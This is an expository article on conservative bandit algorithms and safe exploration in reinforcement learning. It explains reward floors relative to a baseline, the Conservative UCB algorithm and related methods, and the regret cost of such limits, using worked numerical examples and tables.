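# Conservative Bandit Exploration and Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning

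## Learning by trial under a limit on losses

A conservative bandit algorithm learns which of several options gives the highest reward by trying them out, while keeping its total reward above a set fraction of what a trusted default would have earned. Learning by trial loses the most reward at the start, when the algorithm has the least data and makes most of its bad choices. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) sets out the problem using a fictional company, Zonlex, which earns a small sum each time a visitor clicks something on its website.

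Zonlex's engineers have spent years working out what to show on the landing page. The manager suspects that other content would earn considerably more and would like an algorithm to find it. But the company needs cash to keep running and cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any time. Standard bandit algorithms experiment freely in their early rounds and could easily lose more than that.

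Wu and colleagues discuss some familiar remedies. The company could run an A/B test, which shows new content to a fixed share of its visitors. If the share is 10%, the loss cannot exceed 10% even if the new content earns nothing. But it is hard to know when to stop the test. If the two best strategies earn nearly the same, telling them apart takes very long, and stopping sooner gives up part of the gain. Alternatively, the company could keep its existing page until it had saved enough revenue to cover any later loss within its five-year plan before experimenting. That respects the limit, but the company learns nothing while it saves. Wu and colleagues wanted an algorithm that experiments whenever the limit on losses allows and otherwise returns to the existing page.

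### Arms, regret and the optimistic choice

The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A player faces several machines that pay at different average rates. In each round the player pulls one arm and sees what that machine pays, but not what the others would have paid. For Zonlex, each arm is a version of the landing page, and the existing page is the baseline, the trusted arm against which the company measures its losses. Each arm has a mean reward, which is its average over many rounds, and individual rewards vary around it. The learner does not know the means of the new arms at the start.

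In their simulations Wu and colleagues used a baseline with mean 0.5, one better arm with mean 0.6 and three worse arms with mean 0.4. Regret is the reward that a learner loses, over all rounds, by not always choosing the best arm. A round on the baseline adds 0.1 to the regret here. This difference between the best mean and the baseline's mean is the baseline gap, Δ₀. A round on one of the worse arms adds 0.2. A company that stayed with the baseline would have a regret of 100 after 1,000 rounds and 200 after 2,000, and Wu and colleagues count a learner as failing if its regret keeps growing in step with time like this. Good algorithms hold the growth to the square root of the number of rounds, or even to its logarithm. (These sums count means and ignore the luck of single rewards. The literature's name for that version is pseudo-regret.)

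Always playing the baseline is the only strategy that can never lose anything against it, but a learner that does this never learns. Regret compares the learner with the best arm, which nobody knows yet, while Zonlex's 10% limit compares it with the baseline. An algorithm has to do reasonably well on both measures.

To keep regret small, a learner must decide how far to trust its averages. Suppose it has tried one arm 400 times, with an average of 0.5, and another arm four times, with an average of 0.4. The first average is probably close to the true mean, but the second may be well off. Confidence bounds express this uncertainty as an upper and a lower limit that contain the true mean with a stated probability. Their distance from the average shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tries, so if the first arm's upper bound is 0.55, the second arm's is about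 0.9. The UCB ("upper confidence bound") algorithm chooses the arm with the highest upper bound, which here is the second. The learner gains if that arm turns out well, and if it turns out badly, further tries lower its upper bound until UCB chooses another arm.

This optimistic choice works well in the long run, but it ignores the reward lost along the way. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) reports experiments with up to 144 arms, whose means fell in equal steps from 0.8 to 0.2, and a baseline with a mean of 0.7. UCB has to try every arm once before it can compare their averages. With 144 arms, that first pass yields a total reward of 72 on average, nearly 29% less than the roughly 101 the baseline would have yielded. In the experiments, the unconstrained algorithms fell below the permitted level in the early phase, while the conservative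 ones stayed close to or above it.

### States, policies and safe exploration

A slot machine's average payout does not depend on what the player did before. Reinforcement learning, the wider field that includes bandits, also deals with actions that change the situation. For example, a robot that drives into a ditch has to continue from there. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value is the expected total reward from following it.

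Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, treat the bandit as the smallest MDP, with a single state and one-step episodes. Choosing a policy then means choosing an arm, and a limit on losses takes the same form in both settings, except that policy values replace the arms' mean rewards in the MDP. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, raise a difficulty that bandits don't have: an action may give a good reward now but lead to a state from which even the baseline policy collects little.

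Researchers were concerned about losses from exploration before conservative bandits were introduced. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field as learning policies with a high expected return in problems where it matters to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints" during learning, deployment or both. They divide its methods into two groups. The first changes what the learner tries to maximise, for instance by penalising variable returns or counting only the worst case. The second keeps the same goal but changes how the learner explores, using demonstrations, a teacher's advice or a measure of risk. They also observe that most ordinary exploration methods ignore the risk of the actions they try.

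*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration as minimising the undesirable behaviour or harm that arises from an algorithm's learning process. Amodei and colleagues (2016) explain in the original *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that learning can be harmful because exploring means taking actions whose consequences the agent does not understand well. In an Atari game the agent only loses some points, but a robot helicopter may hit the ground, and a badly chosen action may leave an agent in a state it cannot get out of. Some common methods explore by acting at random, and others, such as UCB, assume the best about whatever they have not tried. Neither approach is designed to avoid danger.

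Engineers often deal with this by hard-coding a rule against each known disaster, such as making the helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues think this works when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. They doubt it would work for an agent running a power grid. The more general approaches they list include exploring in simulation, staying within a region from which the agent can recover, and asking a human before a risky step. They also suggest building a baseline policy from expert demonstrations and limiting how far exploration may stray from it.

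A reward floor is close to that last suggestion, but it limits how much reward the learner loses rather than how differently it behaves. The learner may try something quite unlike the baseline if it has accumulated enough reward to cover the possible loss. The floor must also hold during learning, which distinguishes it from the older literature on constrained MDPs. As *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) explains, a constrained MDP restricts which policies count as solutions, often through signals unrelated to the reward, whereas conservative exploration restricts the learning algorithm. Wu and colleagues knew of no earlier work in reinforcement learning that kept a limit on the return throughout learning.

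### The reward floor and the budget

To write the floor down one needs the mean reward of the baseline, μ₀, and the tolerance α, which is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the learner may lose. For Zonlex α is 0.1. Let a₁, a₂ and so on stand for the arms that the learner chooses in rounds 1, 2 and so on, and let μ(a) be the mean reward of arm a. The reward floor of Wu and colleagues is then

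μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t, for every round t from 1 to n.

The left side adds up the means of the arms chosen so far. The right side is the fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned on average by the same round. The budget Z is the difference between the two:

Zₜ = μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) − (1 − α) · μ₀ · t.

The learner meets the floor in round t exactly when Zₜ is zero or more.

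A round on arm a changes the budget by μ(a) − (1 − α)μ₀. With a baseline mean μ₀ of 0.5 and a tolerance α of 0.1, the floor rises by 0.45 each round. A round on the baseline then adds 0.05 to the budget, a round on an arm with mean 0.6 adds 0.15, and a round on an arm with mean 0.4 subtracts 0.05. A round on an arm with mean 0 subtracts 0.45, which nine baseline rounds offset. In general, offsetting such a round takes (1 − α)/α baseline rounds, which is 19 at a tolerance of 5% and 99 at 1%.

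The learner cannot compute this budget exactly because it does not know the means. Conservative UCB, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose, estimates the budget cautiously from lower confidence bounds and plays the baseline when that estimate would otherwise drop below zero. They first assume that the learner knows μ₀, which is reasonable for a default that a company has used for years, and later drop the assumption. The baseline's mean must also be positive, since a percentage of zero or of a negative number gives no sensible allowance.

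### At which rounds, and for which choices

The formula requires the total to be high enough in every round t. A weaker limit would require this only at the end, in round n. A stricter one, the stage-wise constraint, would require each choice to have a mean of at least (1 − α)μ₀, whatever the learner earned before. Ten rounds with the numbers above are enough to show how these limits differ.

| Limit | Nine baseline rounds, then the worthless arm | The worthless arm, then nine baseline rounds |
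|---|---|---|
| Running floor, checked in every round | Met: 4.5 against 4.5 in round 10 | Broken in rounds 1 to 9 |
| Floor checked in round 10 only | Met | Met |
| Stage-wise limit of 0.45 | Broken in round 10 | Broken in round 1 |

The learner makes the same ten choices in both columns, in a different order, and ends with the same expected total. With the worthless arm first, the budget is −0.45 after the first round and rises by 0.05 a round until it reaches zero in round 10. Zonlex needs the running floor because it has to pay wages during those rounds, whereas a company that settled its accounts only at the end would have no reason to object to the early deficit.

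Work before 2016 offered only the last-round version. In *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, Lattimore (2015) studied how small a learner can make its worst-case regret against one chosen arm over a fixed number of rounds, and found that reducing it substantially increases the regret against the other arms. If the chosen arm is the baseline, capping this regret limits losses against the baseline, so his algorithms are natural candidates for Zonlex. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, one of these algorithms, Unbalanced MOSS, did very well on regret but fell below the floor in the early rounds, because it could explore heavily at the start and make up the loss later.

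The stage-wise limit implies the running floor, because if every mean is at least 0.45, any ten of them add up to at least 4.5. The reverse does not hold, as the first column shows. Under the running floor, good rounds offset bad ones, so a learner with a large enough budget may try any arm. Under the stage-wise limit of 0.45, an arm with mean 0.4 is never allowed, however much reward the learner has accumulated. Yang and colleagues point out that the stage-wise limit is independent of the history, while the running floor depends on all of it.

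The choice between the two forms depends on whether gains in one round may offset losses in another. Zonlex can offset them because all its revenue goes into one account. A clinic that assigns treatments probably shouldn't, since a patient who gets a useless drug isn't helped by the good one that the previous nine patients got. Both forms are in current use. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) requires the expected reward of each choice to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's in that round, and *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) use the same rule. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) instead applies the running floor to learners that show a user two items and find out only which one the user prefers. The running score of the better item has to stay above 1 − α times the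 baseline's.

A stage-wise learner must also establish that an arm is good enough before first trying it, so it needs a way to infer one arm's reward from another's.

### A baseline or an outside threshold

Some limits use a fixed threshold instead of a baseline. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) requires every arm the learner selects to have, with high probability, an expected reward no lower than a threshold set in advance. The learner starts with one arm known to be safe, which need not have a high reward. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) applies the threshold to a separate cost signal, so a choice with a high reward can still violate the limit.

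When the baseline has one fixed and known mean, a floor relative to the baseline and an outside threshold are mostly two ways of stating the same limit. For example, a tolerance of 10% below a mean of 0.5 is a threshold of 0.45. The two limits differ when the baseline's reward varies from round to round, as it will if visitors differ or trade is seasonal. In a bad month the relative floor falls, because the default page would have earned less too, so the learner isn't penalized for the season. The outside threshold doesn't change. It may be the limit that matters to a company with a loan to service, but in some months there may be no page on the site that can meet it. With a relative floor, the baseline is always a safe choice, as long as the floor applies to expected rewards.

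Safe reinforcement learning usually defines safety by a threshold that the designer supplies. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven common ways to write a safety constraint. They differ in whether the limit applies to a total or to each step, and in whether it must hold on average, with a certain probability or always. Some limit a cost, and others limit visits to unsafe states. All seven use a threshold supplied by the designer, and none compares the learner with a default policy. In two of them, the threshold may change over time.

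A limit relative to a baseline can also take forms other than a percentage. The reward floor permits a loss of αμ₀ per round, which with the numbers above adds up to 5 after 100 rounds and 500 after 10,000. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead bounds the total expected loss against the baseline by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of time. Over a long run this is much stricter than any fixed percentage, because the permitted loss per round shrinks towards zero.

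### Expected or realised reward

Everything so far has concerned mean rewards, but a company has to pay its bills from the rewards it actually receives. Wu and colleagues begin with a floor on these realised rewards. The learner's total must be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned in the same rounds. However, the learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose, so after any round on an arm other than the baseline, it does not know the baseline's total. For arms with random rewards, Wu and colleagues use means for both the learner and the baseline.

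Noise alone can break a floor of 0.45 a round on realised rewards. Suppose that each visit to the page gives a reward of either 0 or 1 and that the baseline gives 1 half the time, so its mean is again 0.5. If the learner plays the baseline in round one, its most cautious choice, it still has a 50% chance of receiving 0 and falling below the floor. The best arm in the set, with mean 0.6, would fall below it 40% of the time. Garcelon and colleagues conclude that a floor on realised rewards is "impossible to achieve" in general, since even the optimal policy may violate it through bad luck.

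The problem eases with time. A learner that plays only this baseline has about a 38% chance of being below the floor in round 10, about 14% in round 100, and less than 0.1% in round 1,000. This is because the effect of luck on the total grows with the square root of the number of rounds (typically about 5 after 100 rounds and 16 after 1,000), while the allowed shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds (5 after 100 and 50 after 1,000). Garcelon and colleagues consider adding slack of this square-root size to a realised-reward floor, but reject the idea because the condition would become looser and looser. The slack does grow in absolute terms, but it shrinks as a share of the total. It might be acceptable for a site with heavy traffic after the first day, but it would rule out a strict guarantee about the first hundred visits.

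Most papers therefore put the limit on means, guaranteeing that the learner's choices were good enough on average, regardless of the rewards it happened to draw. This guarantee comes in two strengths. In the main version of Wu and colleagues, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen arms' means satisfy the floor in every round, where δ is a small number that the user picks. In the weaker version, the floor has to hold only on average over the learner's possible runs. An algorithm whose choices averaged 0.6 in half of its runs and 0.3 in the other half would meet a floor of 0.45 on average but fall well below it half the time. A company that will run the algorithm once should therefore want the high-probability version. It can also have both, because Wu and colleagues obtain the average version from the same algorithm by setting δ to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, and tightening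 the tolerance slightly, from 0.1 to about 0.0999 for a run of 10,000 rounds.

In *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, Cheng (2026) studies a baseline whose own reward is uncertain. The guarantee also covers conditional means and holds with high probability.

Du and colleagues are the main exception. They have in mind users for whom even a small chance of failure is too much, such as a start-up that must earn enough to cover its debt or a fund manager who has promised clients a return. Their floor applies to the rewards that the learner actually receives, and it holds with certainty in every round. This is possible because they assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no try can have a negative reward. They also assume that the baseline gives a known, constant, positive reward, like interest on a bank deposit, so the learner can fall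 back on it without relying on luck.

Given these assumptions, the learner checks before each round whether its total reward would still meet the floor if the next try earned zero. With a constant baseline reward of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.1, the first try comes in round 10, when nine baseline rounds have earned 4.5 and the floor is also 4.5. If the try earns 0, the learner has to go back to the baseline for nine more rounds. If it earns 1, the total is 5.5, and the learner can try twice more in a row even if both tries earn nothing. The test relies on reward already collected instead of confidence bounds, and Du and colleagues found in their experiments that the learner fell back on the baseline less often than algorithms that use lower confidence bounds.

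The assumption about the baseline is hard to meet for a company like Zonlex, whose existing page earns different amounts from hour to hour. Du and colleagues say in a footnote that a random baseline reward also works if it stays within a known interval whose lower end is above zero. That can work if the floor depends on what the baseline would have paid in the same rounds, because each round on the baseline then adds at least a little to the budget. It cannot work with a fixed floor of 0.45 a round if the baseline sometimes pays 0.3, since the learner could fall below the floor in the first round even by playing the baseline. A page that earns either 0 or 1 per visit fails even the relaxed condition. Wu and colleagues make a similar assumption in the one setting where they also apply the limit to realised rewards. The default arm there pays a fixed amount in every round, while the other arms'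 rewards may follow any pattern, even one chosen by an adversary.

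## Running Conservative UCB round by round

Conservative UCB is the ordinary UCB algorithm with one check added before each choice. The user supplies the number K of arms other than the baseline, the baseline's mean μ₀, the tolerance α, a permitted failure probability δ, and a function ψ that sets the width of the confidence bounds. Wu and colleagues assume that every mean lies between 0 and 1, and that the noise in each reward is no more extreme than normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

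### The steps of a round

1. The learner computes confidence bounds for every arm. If it has tried an arm s times and received m on average, the bounds are m plus and minus √(ψ(s)/s). It replaces a negative lower bound with 0, since no mean is below 0. An untried arm has a lower bound of 0 and an unlimited upper bound. For the baseline, both bounds equal μ₀.
2. It finds the optimistic choice, the arm j with the highest upper bound.
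3. It computes a lower bound on what the budget would be if it played j.
4. If that figure is zero or more, it plays j. Otherwise it falls back to the baseline.

The figure in step 3 is the certified budget, the part of the budget that the learner can be confident of having. With L(a) for the current lower bound of arm a, it is

ξₜ = L(a₁) + … + L(aₜ₋₁) + L(j) − (1 − α) · μ₀ · t.

This is the formula for the true budget with lower bounds in place of the unknown means.

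In the earlier example, the baseline mean is 0.5 and the tolerance is 0.1. In round 1 the optimistic choice is an untried arm, but playing it would put the certified budget at −0.45, so the learner plays the baseline instead. Each baseline play adds 0.05 to the budget, so after nine of them the learner can make its first try in round 10. One noisy reward is too little evidence to raise that arm's lower bound above 0, so the next try has to wait until round 20. The baseline plays give the learner no new information, because it already knows μ₀ and the other arms' bounds change only when it plays them.

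For the same reason, the learner stays with the baseline permanently once μ₀ is higher than every other arm's upper bound. If the confidence bounds hold, the baseline is then the best arm, so playing it adds no regret.

### Old rounds at today's lower bounds

The sum in step 3 values every past round at the arm's current lower bound, not the one it had when the learner played it. In the example below, an arm whose average reward stays at 0.6 has a lower bound barely above 0 after 142 tries and 0.22 after 400. Each of the 400 tries then counts for 0.22, including the first 142, which counted for nothing when the learner made them. Revaluing those 142 tries adds about 31.5 to the certified budget, as much as 630 fallbacks would. This is legitimate because the floor counts mean rewards and an arm's mean stays the same, so the learner can use later tries to judge what the earlier ones were worth.

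Cheng measured how much this matters by simulating a related algorithm for rewards that depend linearly on known features. One version fixed the value of each round at the time of play, while another could also revalue all past rounds. When the only earlier data came from the baseline, the first version fell back to the baseline in 91.8% of 200 rounds and the second in 12.1%. The first version kept the low values it had assigned to early rounds, when its estimates were uncertain.

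Revaluation can also lower the certified budget. If an arm's later rewards lower its average, its earlier rounds lose credit too, and the total may drop below zero. Cheng's algorithm therefore keeps the larger of the credit carried forward and the recomputed figure. Conservative UCB uses only the recomputed figure, and if the test fails, it plays the baseline arm until the test passes again.

### Why the floor holds in every round

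Suppose that no lower bound ever exceeds the true mean of its arm. The true budget starts at zero. When the learner plays the optimistic choice, the certified budget is zero or more, and the true budget is at least as large. When the learner falls back, the true budget grows by αμ₀, so it stays at zero or above if it was there before. Every round is one of these two cases, so the true budget never drops below zero. This holds even if a downward revaluation makes the certified budget negative during fallbacks.

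The guarantee therefore depends on all the confidence bounds holding at once, for every arm and in every round. The simplest ψ that Wu and colleagues offer for this is

ψ(s) = 2 · log(K · s³/δ),

with the natural logarithm. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its mean, the average after s tries is too high by more than √(ψ(s)/s) with a probability of at most δ/(K·s³). Adding this up over K arms and all possible numbers of tries gives δ · (1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …), which is about 1.2δ. The cube keeps the sum finite however long the learner runs, so the guarantee needs no end date.

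Wu and colleagues give the total as δ. Strictly, this calculation gives 1.2δ for the lower bounds, which the floor depends on, and 2.4δ for the upper and lower bounds together. To bring the total down to δ, a user can divide δ by 2.4 at the start, which barely widens the intervals because their width depends on δ only through a logarithm.

### What it costs to clear one arm

The learner falls back more often when the intervals are wider. Suppose K = 4, δ = 0.0001, the baseline mean is 0.5, the tolerance is 0.1 and ψ is the simple version above. Suppose also that one arm's observed average is always exactly 0.6. Its lower bound stays at 0 while √(ψ(s)/s) is at least 0.6, which holds for the first 141 tries, and rises above 0 after the 142nd. Each of these 142 tries uses 0.45 of the certified budget, although the arm is better than the baseline and each try really adds 0.15. Each fallback adds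 0.05, so the learner needs nine fallbacks for each try and 1,278 for all 142.

Trying the arm still uses certified budget after that, but more slowly. From the 142nd try onwards, each new try raises the arm's lower bound, which also raises the value credited to earlier tries, so the budget used per try falls from 0.45 to about 0.18. The total used peaks at about 101 after some 830 tries, equivalent to just over 2,000 fallbacks. Further tries then add to the certified budget.

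These figures depend heavily on the noise. Wu and colleagues allow for noise with a standard deviation of 1, which is a lot for rewards with means between 0 and 1. Rewards that are always between 0 and 1, such as clicks, have a noise scale of at most 0.5 for the purposes of Hoeffding's inequality, and this halves the width of the intervals. The number of tries falls by much more than half:

| Noise scale | Interval | Tries until the lower bound exceeds 0 | Fallbacks needed |
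|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple | 142 | 1,278 |
| 1 | Tighter | 97 | 873 |
| 0.5 | Simple | 29 | 261 |
| 0.5 | Tighter | 24 | 216 |
| 0.1 | Simple | 1 | 9 |

The tighter interval uses a second ψ, which Wu and colleagues recommend in practice. This ψ grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of s, so it barely increases as the number of tries s rises. A reviewer for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, found this slow growth "a little magical" and asked for a proof.

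The printed formula for the tighter interval seems to lack a factor of 2, which is included in the table's calculations. Without it, if the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, the probability that the bounds fail after just one try of each of the four arms would be about 0.0004, four times the permitted δ. Using the printed formula would require only 432 fallbacks in the table's first setting, but the stated guarantee would not hold.

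In a real run the learner has to test several arms at once. Suppose the other three arms each have a mean of 0.4, the noise scale is still 1, the learner still uses the simple interval, and every observed average equals its true mean. After 10,000 rounds the learner has played the baseline roughly 8,500 times, the best arm 800 times and each of the others 240 times. Its certified budget is close to zero, so it still plays the baseline in most rounds. Its true budget is about 510, enough to cover more than 1,100 plays of an arm that always gives zero reward.

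### Tighter tests and better fallbacks

Given that unused budget, the learner may be held back by the floor itself or only by its cautious way of checking the floor. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, compared Conservative UCB with a version that checks the floor using the true means, which is possible only in a simulation. That version had almost the same regret as unconstrained UCB, while Conservative UCB had much more, so nearly all the extra regret in their simulation came from loose lower bounds.

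They propose a less conservative test, in which the learner adds up the rewards it actually received from arms other than the baseline and subtracts one allowance for luck in the total. It uses a lower bound only for the arm it is about to play. Good luck on one arm partly cancels bad luck on another in the total, whereas separate lower bounds allow for every arm's average being too high at once.

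For example, suppose the learner from the last illustration has tried the best arm 500 times and each of the three worse arms 178 times. The true means of these tries add up to about 514. Bounding each arm separately gives a lower bound of 129 on that total, all of it from the best arm, while the test on the total gives about 274. If the learner has tried only one arm, there are no estimation errors from different arms to cancel, and the new test can be slightly worse. Garcelon and colleagues say they cannot prove it is always tighter.

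Wu and colleagues also suggest improving the fallback by playing the arm with the highest lower bound instead of always playing the baseline. The baseline's lower bound is μ₀, so the learner picks another arm only when that arm's lower bound is higher. As long as the confidence bounds hold, this adds at least as much to the budget and incurs less regret. Wu and colleagues prefer this version in practice but argue that it improves the regret by at most a constant factor. With the simple interval and a noise scale of 1, an arm that averages 0.6 needs about 7,470 tries before its lower bound passes 0.5, so in a run of 10,000 rounds the change would hardly ever affect which arm is played.

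Another ICML reviewer asked why the algorithm does not simply choose the arm with the highest upper bound among those that pass the budget test. Garcelon and colleagues later developed an algorithm that uses this rule. Conservative UCB plays the baseline whenever its first choice fails the test, but their algorithm looks for another arm that passes and may still be better than the baseline. The rule makes no difference at the start, when all the lower bounds are 0 and the arms all pass or all fail.

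Garcelon and colleagues tested these changes on ten arms with rewards of 0 or 1, using the fourth-best arm as the baseline, a tolerance of 5% and a million rounds. They generated 70 such problems and reported the one on which their full algorithm improved least on Conservative UCB. On that problem, the new test alone cut the regret by 43%, the new choice of arm alone by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. The new choice of arm did much better than falling back to the highest lower bound. These gains are more convincing than an average would be because they come from the least favourable of the 70 problems, although all 70 were generated the same way.

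### When the baseline's mean is unknown

A company may not know μ₀, for example because its default page is new. The learner then has to estimate μ₀ from its own rounds on the baseline, using confidence bounds as for any other arm. Errors in either direction are a problem because μ₀ enters the budget twice. An overestimate would inflate the reward counted for the baseline rounds, and an underestimate would set the floor too low.

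Wu and colleagues solve this by combining the two before applying a bound. If the learner has played the baseline T₀ times before round t, the terms with μ₀ add up to

(T₀ − (1 − α) · t) · μ₀.

When the bracket is negative, a higher μ₀ makes the budget smaller, so the learner substitutes the baseline's upper bound for μ₀. When the bracket is zero or positive, the baseline rounds alone meet the floor for any μ₀, because no other arm can have a negative mean. The upper bound is therefore safe in both cases.

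Not knowing μ₀ makes no difference at first. While the lower bounds of the other arms are all 0, the test passes exactly when the bracket is zero or more, whatever the value of μ₀. At a tolerance of 10%, this again means nine baseline rounds for each try. Later, not knowing μ₀ makes the test harder to pass. Suppose the learner has played the baseline 8,000 times when it reaches round 10,000. If it knows that μ₀ is 0.5, the other arms have to contribute a certified reward of 500. If it has to estimate μ₀ with the simple interval and a noise scale of 1, they have to contribute about 597.

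### When the floor need hold only on average

To guarantee the floor on average over possible runs, the learner uses the slightly tighter tolerance mentioned earlier, α′ = (α − δ)/(1 − δ), with δ = 1/n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the confidence bounds hold and the means of the arms it chooses add up to at least (1 − α′)μ₀t. Otherwise they add up to at least 0. The average is therefore at least (1 − δ)(1 − α′)μ₀t = (1 − α)μ₀t.

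This works only if α is larger than 1/n. With a smaller tolerance, the total loss allowed over the run is less than the baseline earns in a single round, which is too little for any algorithm to explore much.

### The simulation and Unbalanced MOSS

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on the five arms introduced earlier, with means of 0.5 for the baseline, 0.6 for the best arm and 0.4 for the other three. In one experiment they fixed the horizon at 10,000 rounds and varied the tolerance from 0 to 1. In the other they fixed the tolerance at 0.1 and extended the horizon to 100,000. They set δ to 1/n, averaged about 4,000 runs for each point and plotted the regret per round, which would be 0.1 for a learner that always played the baseline.

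The regret of Conservative UCB rose above that of UCB as the tolerance approached zero. At a tolerance of 0.1 it was clearly higher over short runs but nearly as low as UCB's over long ones. The illustration above behaves in the same way. If the learner carries on beyond round 10,000, the tries of the best arm eventually add more to the certified budget than the other arms draw from it. The fallbacks then stop after about 15,000 rounds, at a total of some 11,500, and from there on the learner chooses exactly as UCB would. (Wu and colleagues do not report the noise level or the interval behind their curves, so the numbers need not match.)

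Withholding μ₀ from the algorithm made a relatively small difference. The version given μ₀ did better even at a tolerance of 1, where the floor is zero and never binds, because an exact value for one arm also helps an unconstrained learner. Wu and colleagues also ran BudgetFirst, which builds up its whole budget before it explores.

Unbalanced MOSS, the algorithm by Lattimore, favours the baseline without keeping any account of the budget. The user chooses a target Bᵢ for the worst-case regret against each arm i, with a smaller target for the baseline. The learner then plays the arm with the highest value of

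average reward + √((4/s) · log(nᵢ/s)) − √(1/nᵢ), where nᵢ = (n/Bᵢ)²,

and counts the logarithm as 0 when it would be negative. A smaller target means a larger nᵢ, which widens the bonus for uncertainty and shrinks the deduction at the end.

At a horizon of 10,000 and a tolerance of 0.1, the tuning by Wu and colleagues gives a target of about 143 for the baseline and 280 for each other arm. After 100 tries of each, the learner prefers another arm only if its average is about 0.09 higher than the baseline's. This preference for the baseline limits losses over the whole run. However, the rule does not depend on the reward collected so far, and the learner has to try every arm once before it can compare them. If it begins with one of the arms with a mean of 0.4, it is below the floor in the first round.

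This freedom to explore early gave Unbalanced MOSS significantly lower regret than Conservative UCB in the simulation, but its guarantee is also weaker in other ways. It holds only on average over possible runs, so a single run may end below the floor. Lattimore's theorem also limits the regret only to 252 times the target. For the baseline in this simulation, that bound is 36,000, but the baseline's total expected reward over 10,000 rounds is 5,000, so the theorem does not establish the floor at this horizon even for the last round. The tuning also requires both μ₀ and n in advance, so a company that extends the run has to choose new targets.

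## What the reward floor costs

Each fallback adds the baseline gap Δ₀ to the regret, so the regret added by the floor depends on how many fallbacks the learner needs. In the long illustration of Conservative UCB, about 11,500 fallbacks at a gap of 0.1 added about 1,150 to the regret. Yang and colleagues use a short argument to estimate the number of fallbacks for any learner with a known limit on its ordinary regret. The argument also shows which baselines make a floor add a lot of regret.

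### The largest shortfall

Set the fallbacks aside and count only the rounds in which the learner explores. Suppose that after t such rounds its regret is C√t, where C is a constant that depends on the problem. For a good bandit algorithm, C² is about the number of arms, ignoring constant factors and logarithms. The best arm has a mean of μ₀ + Δ₀, so the means of the learner's choices add up to (μ₀ + Δ₀)t − C√t. The floor for the same rounds is (1 − α)μ₀t. The exploring rounds therefore fall short of the floor by

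C√t − (Δ₀ + αμ₀) · t.

With five arms (C² = 5), a baseline mean of 0.5, a baseline gap of 0.1 and a tolerance of 10%, the shortfall after t exploring rounds is √(5t) − 0.15t. It is about 5.6 after 10 rounds, peaks at 8.3 after 56, and returns to zero after 222. From then on, the learner has found good enough arms to stay above the floor without help from the baseline.

In general the expression is a parabola in √t. It peaks after C²/(4(Δ₀ + αμ₀)²) exploring rounds, at a value of

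C²/(4(Δ₀ + αμ₀)).

The learner has to cover this shortfall with budget from baseline rounds. Each of them adds αμ₀, so it needs

C²/(4αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀)) baseline rounds,

and multiplying by Δ₀ gives the extra regret:

C²Δ₀/(4αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀)).

This count is the same whether the learner plays the baseline rounds at the start or scatters them through the run, and it does not depend on the length of the run. Ordinary regret keeps growing with the square root of time, but the regret added by the floor stops growing once the learner has covered its worst shortfall.

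### Good and poor baselines

The next table applies the formulas to five arms and a baseline mean of 0.5. It covers a poor baseline, whose mean is 0.1 below the best arm's, and a good one, whose mean is 0.001 below.

| Baseline gap Δ₀ | Tolerance α | Largest shortfall | Baseline rounds needed | Extra regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 8.3 | 167 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 11.9 | 2,380 | 238 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 24.5 | 490 | 0.5 |
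| 0.001 | 1% | 208 | 41,700 | 42 |

The learner has to play a good baseline for more rounds than a poor one. The best arm earns hardly more than a good baseline, so even a learner that has found that arm makes up lost reward slowly. Each of those baseline rounds adds very little regret, though. At a tolerance of 1%, the good baseline needs over 17 times as many rounds as the poor one but adds less than a fifth as much regret.

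The extra regret stays below C²/(4αμ₀) however poor the baseline is. This bound is 25 at a tolerance of 10% and 250 at 1%. A larger gap adds more regret per baseline round, but exploration also starts to yield more reward than the baseline sooner, and the two effects nearly cancel once Δ₀ is well above αμ₀. Cutting the tolerance from 10% to 1% multiplies the extra regret by 14 with a poor baseline and by 85 with the good baseline, where it starts very low.

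The 41,700 rounds on the old page are due mainly to the baseline being good, not to the floor. Exploring beats staying with the baseline only once the learner's regret, C√t, is smaller than Δ₀t, where Δ₀ is the gap between the baseline and the best page. This takes C²/Δ₀² exploring rounds, which is 500 for a gap of 0.1 and five million for a gap of 0.001. C√t is an upper limit, so it can take fewer rounds if the problem is easy or the learner is lucky. If the existing page is within 0.001 of the best, a company with modest traffic has little reason to run a learner, with or without a floor.

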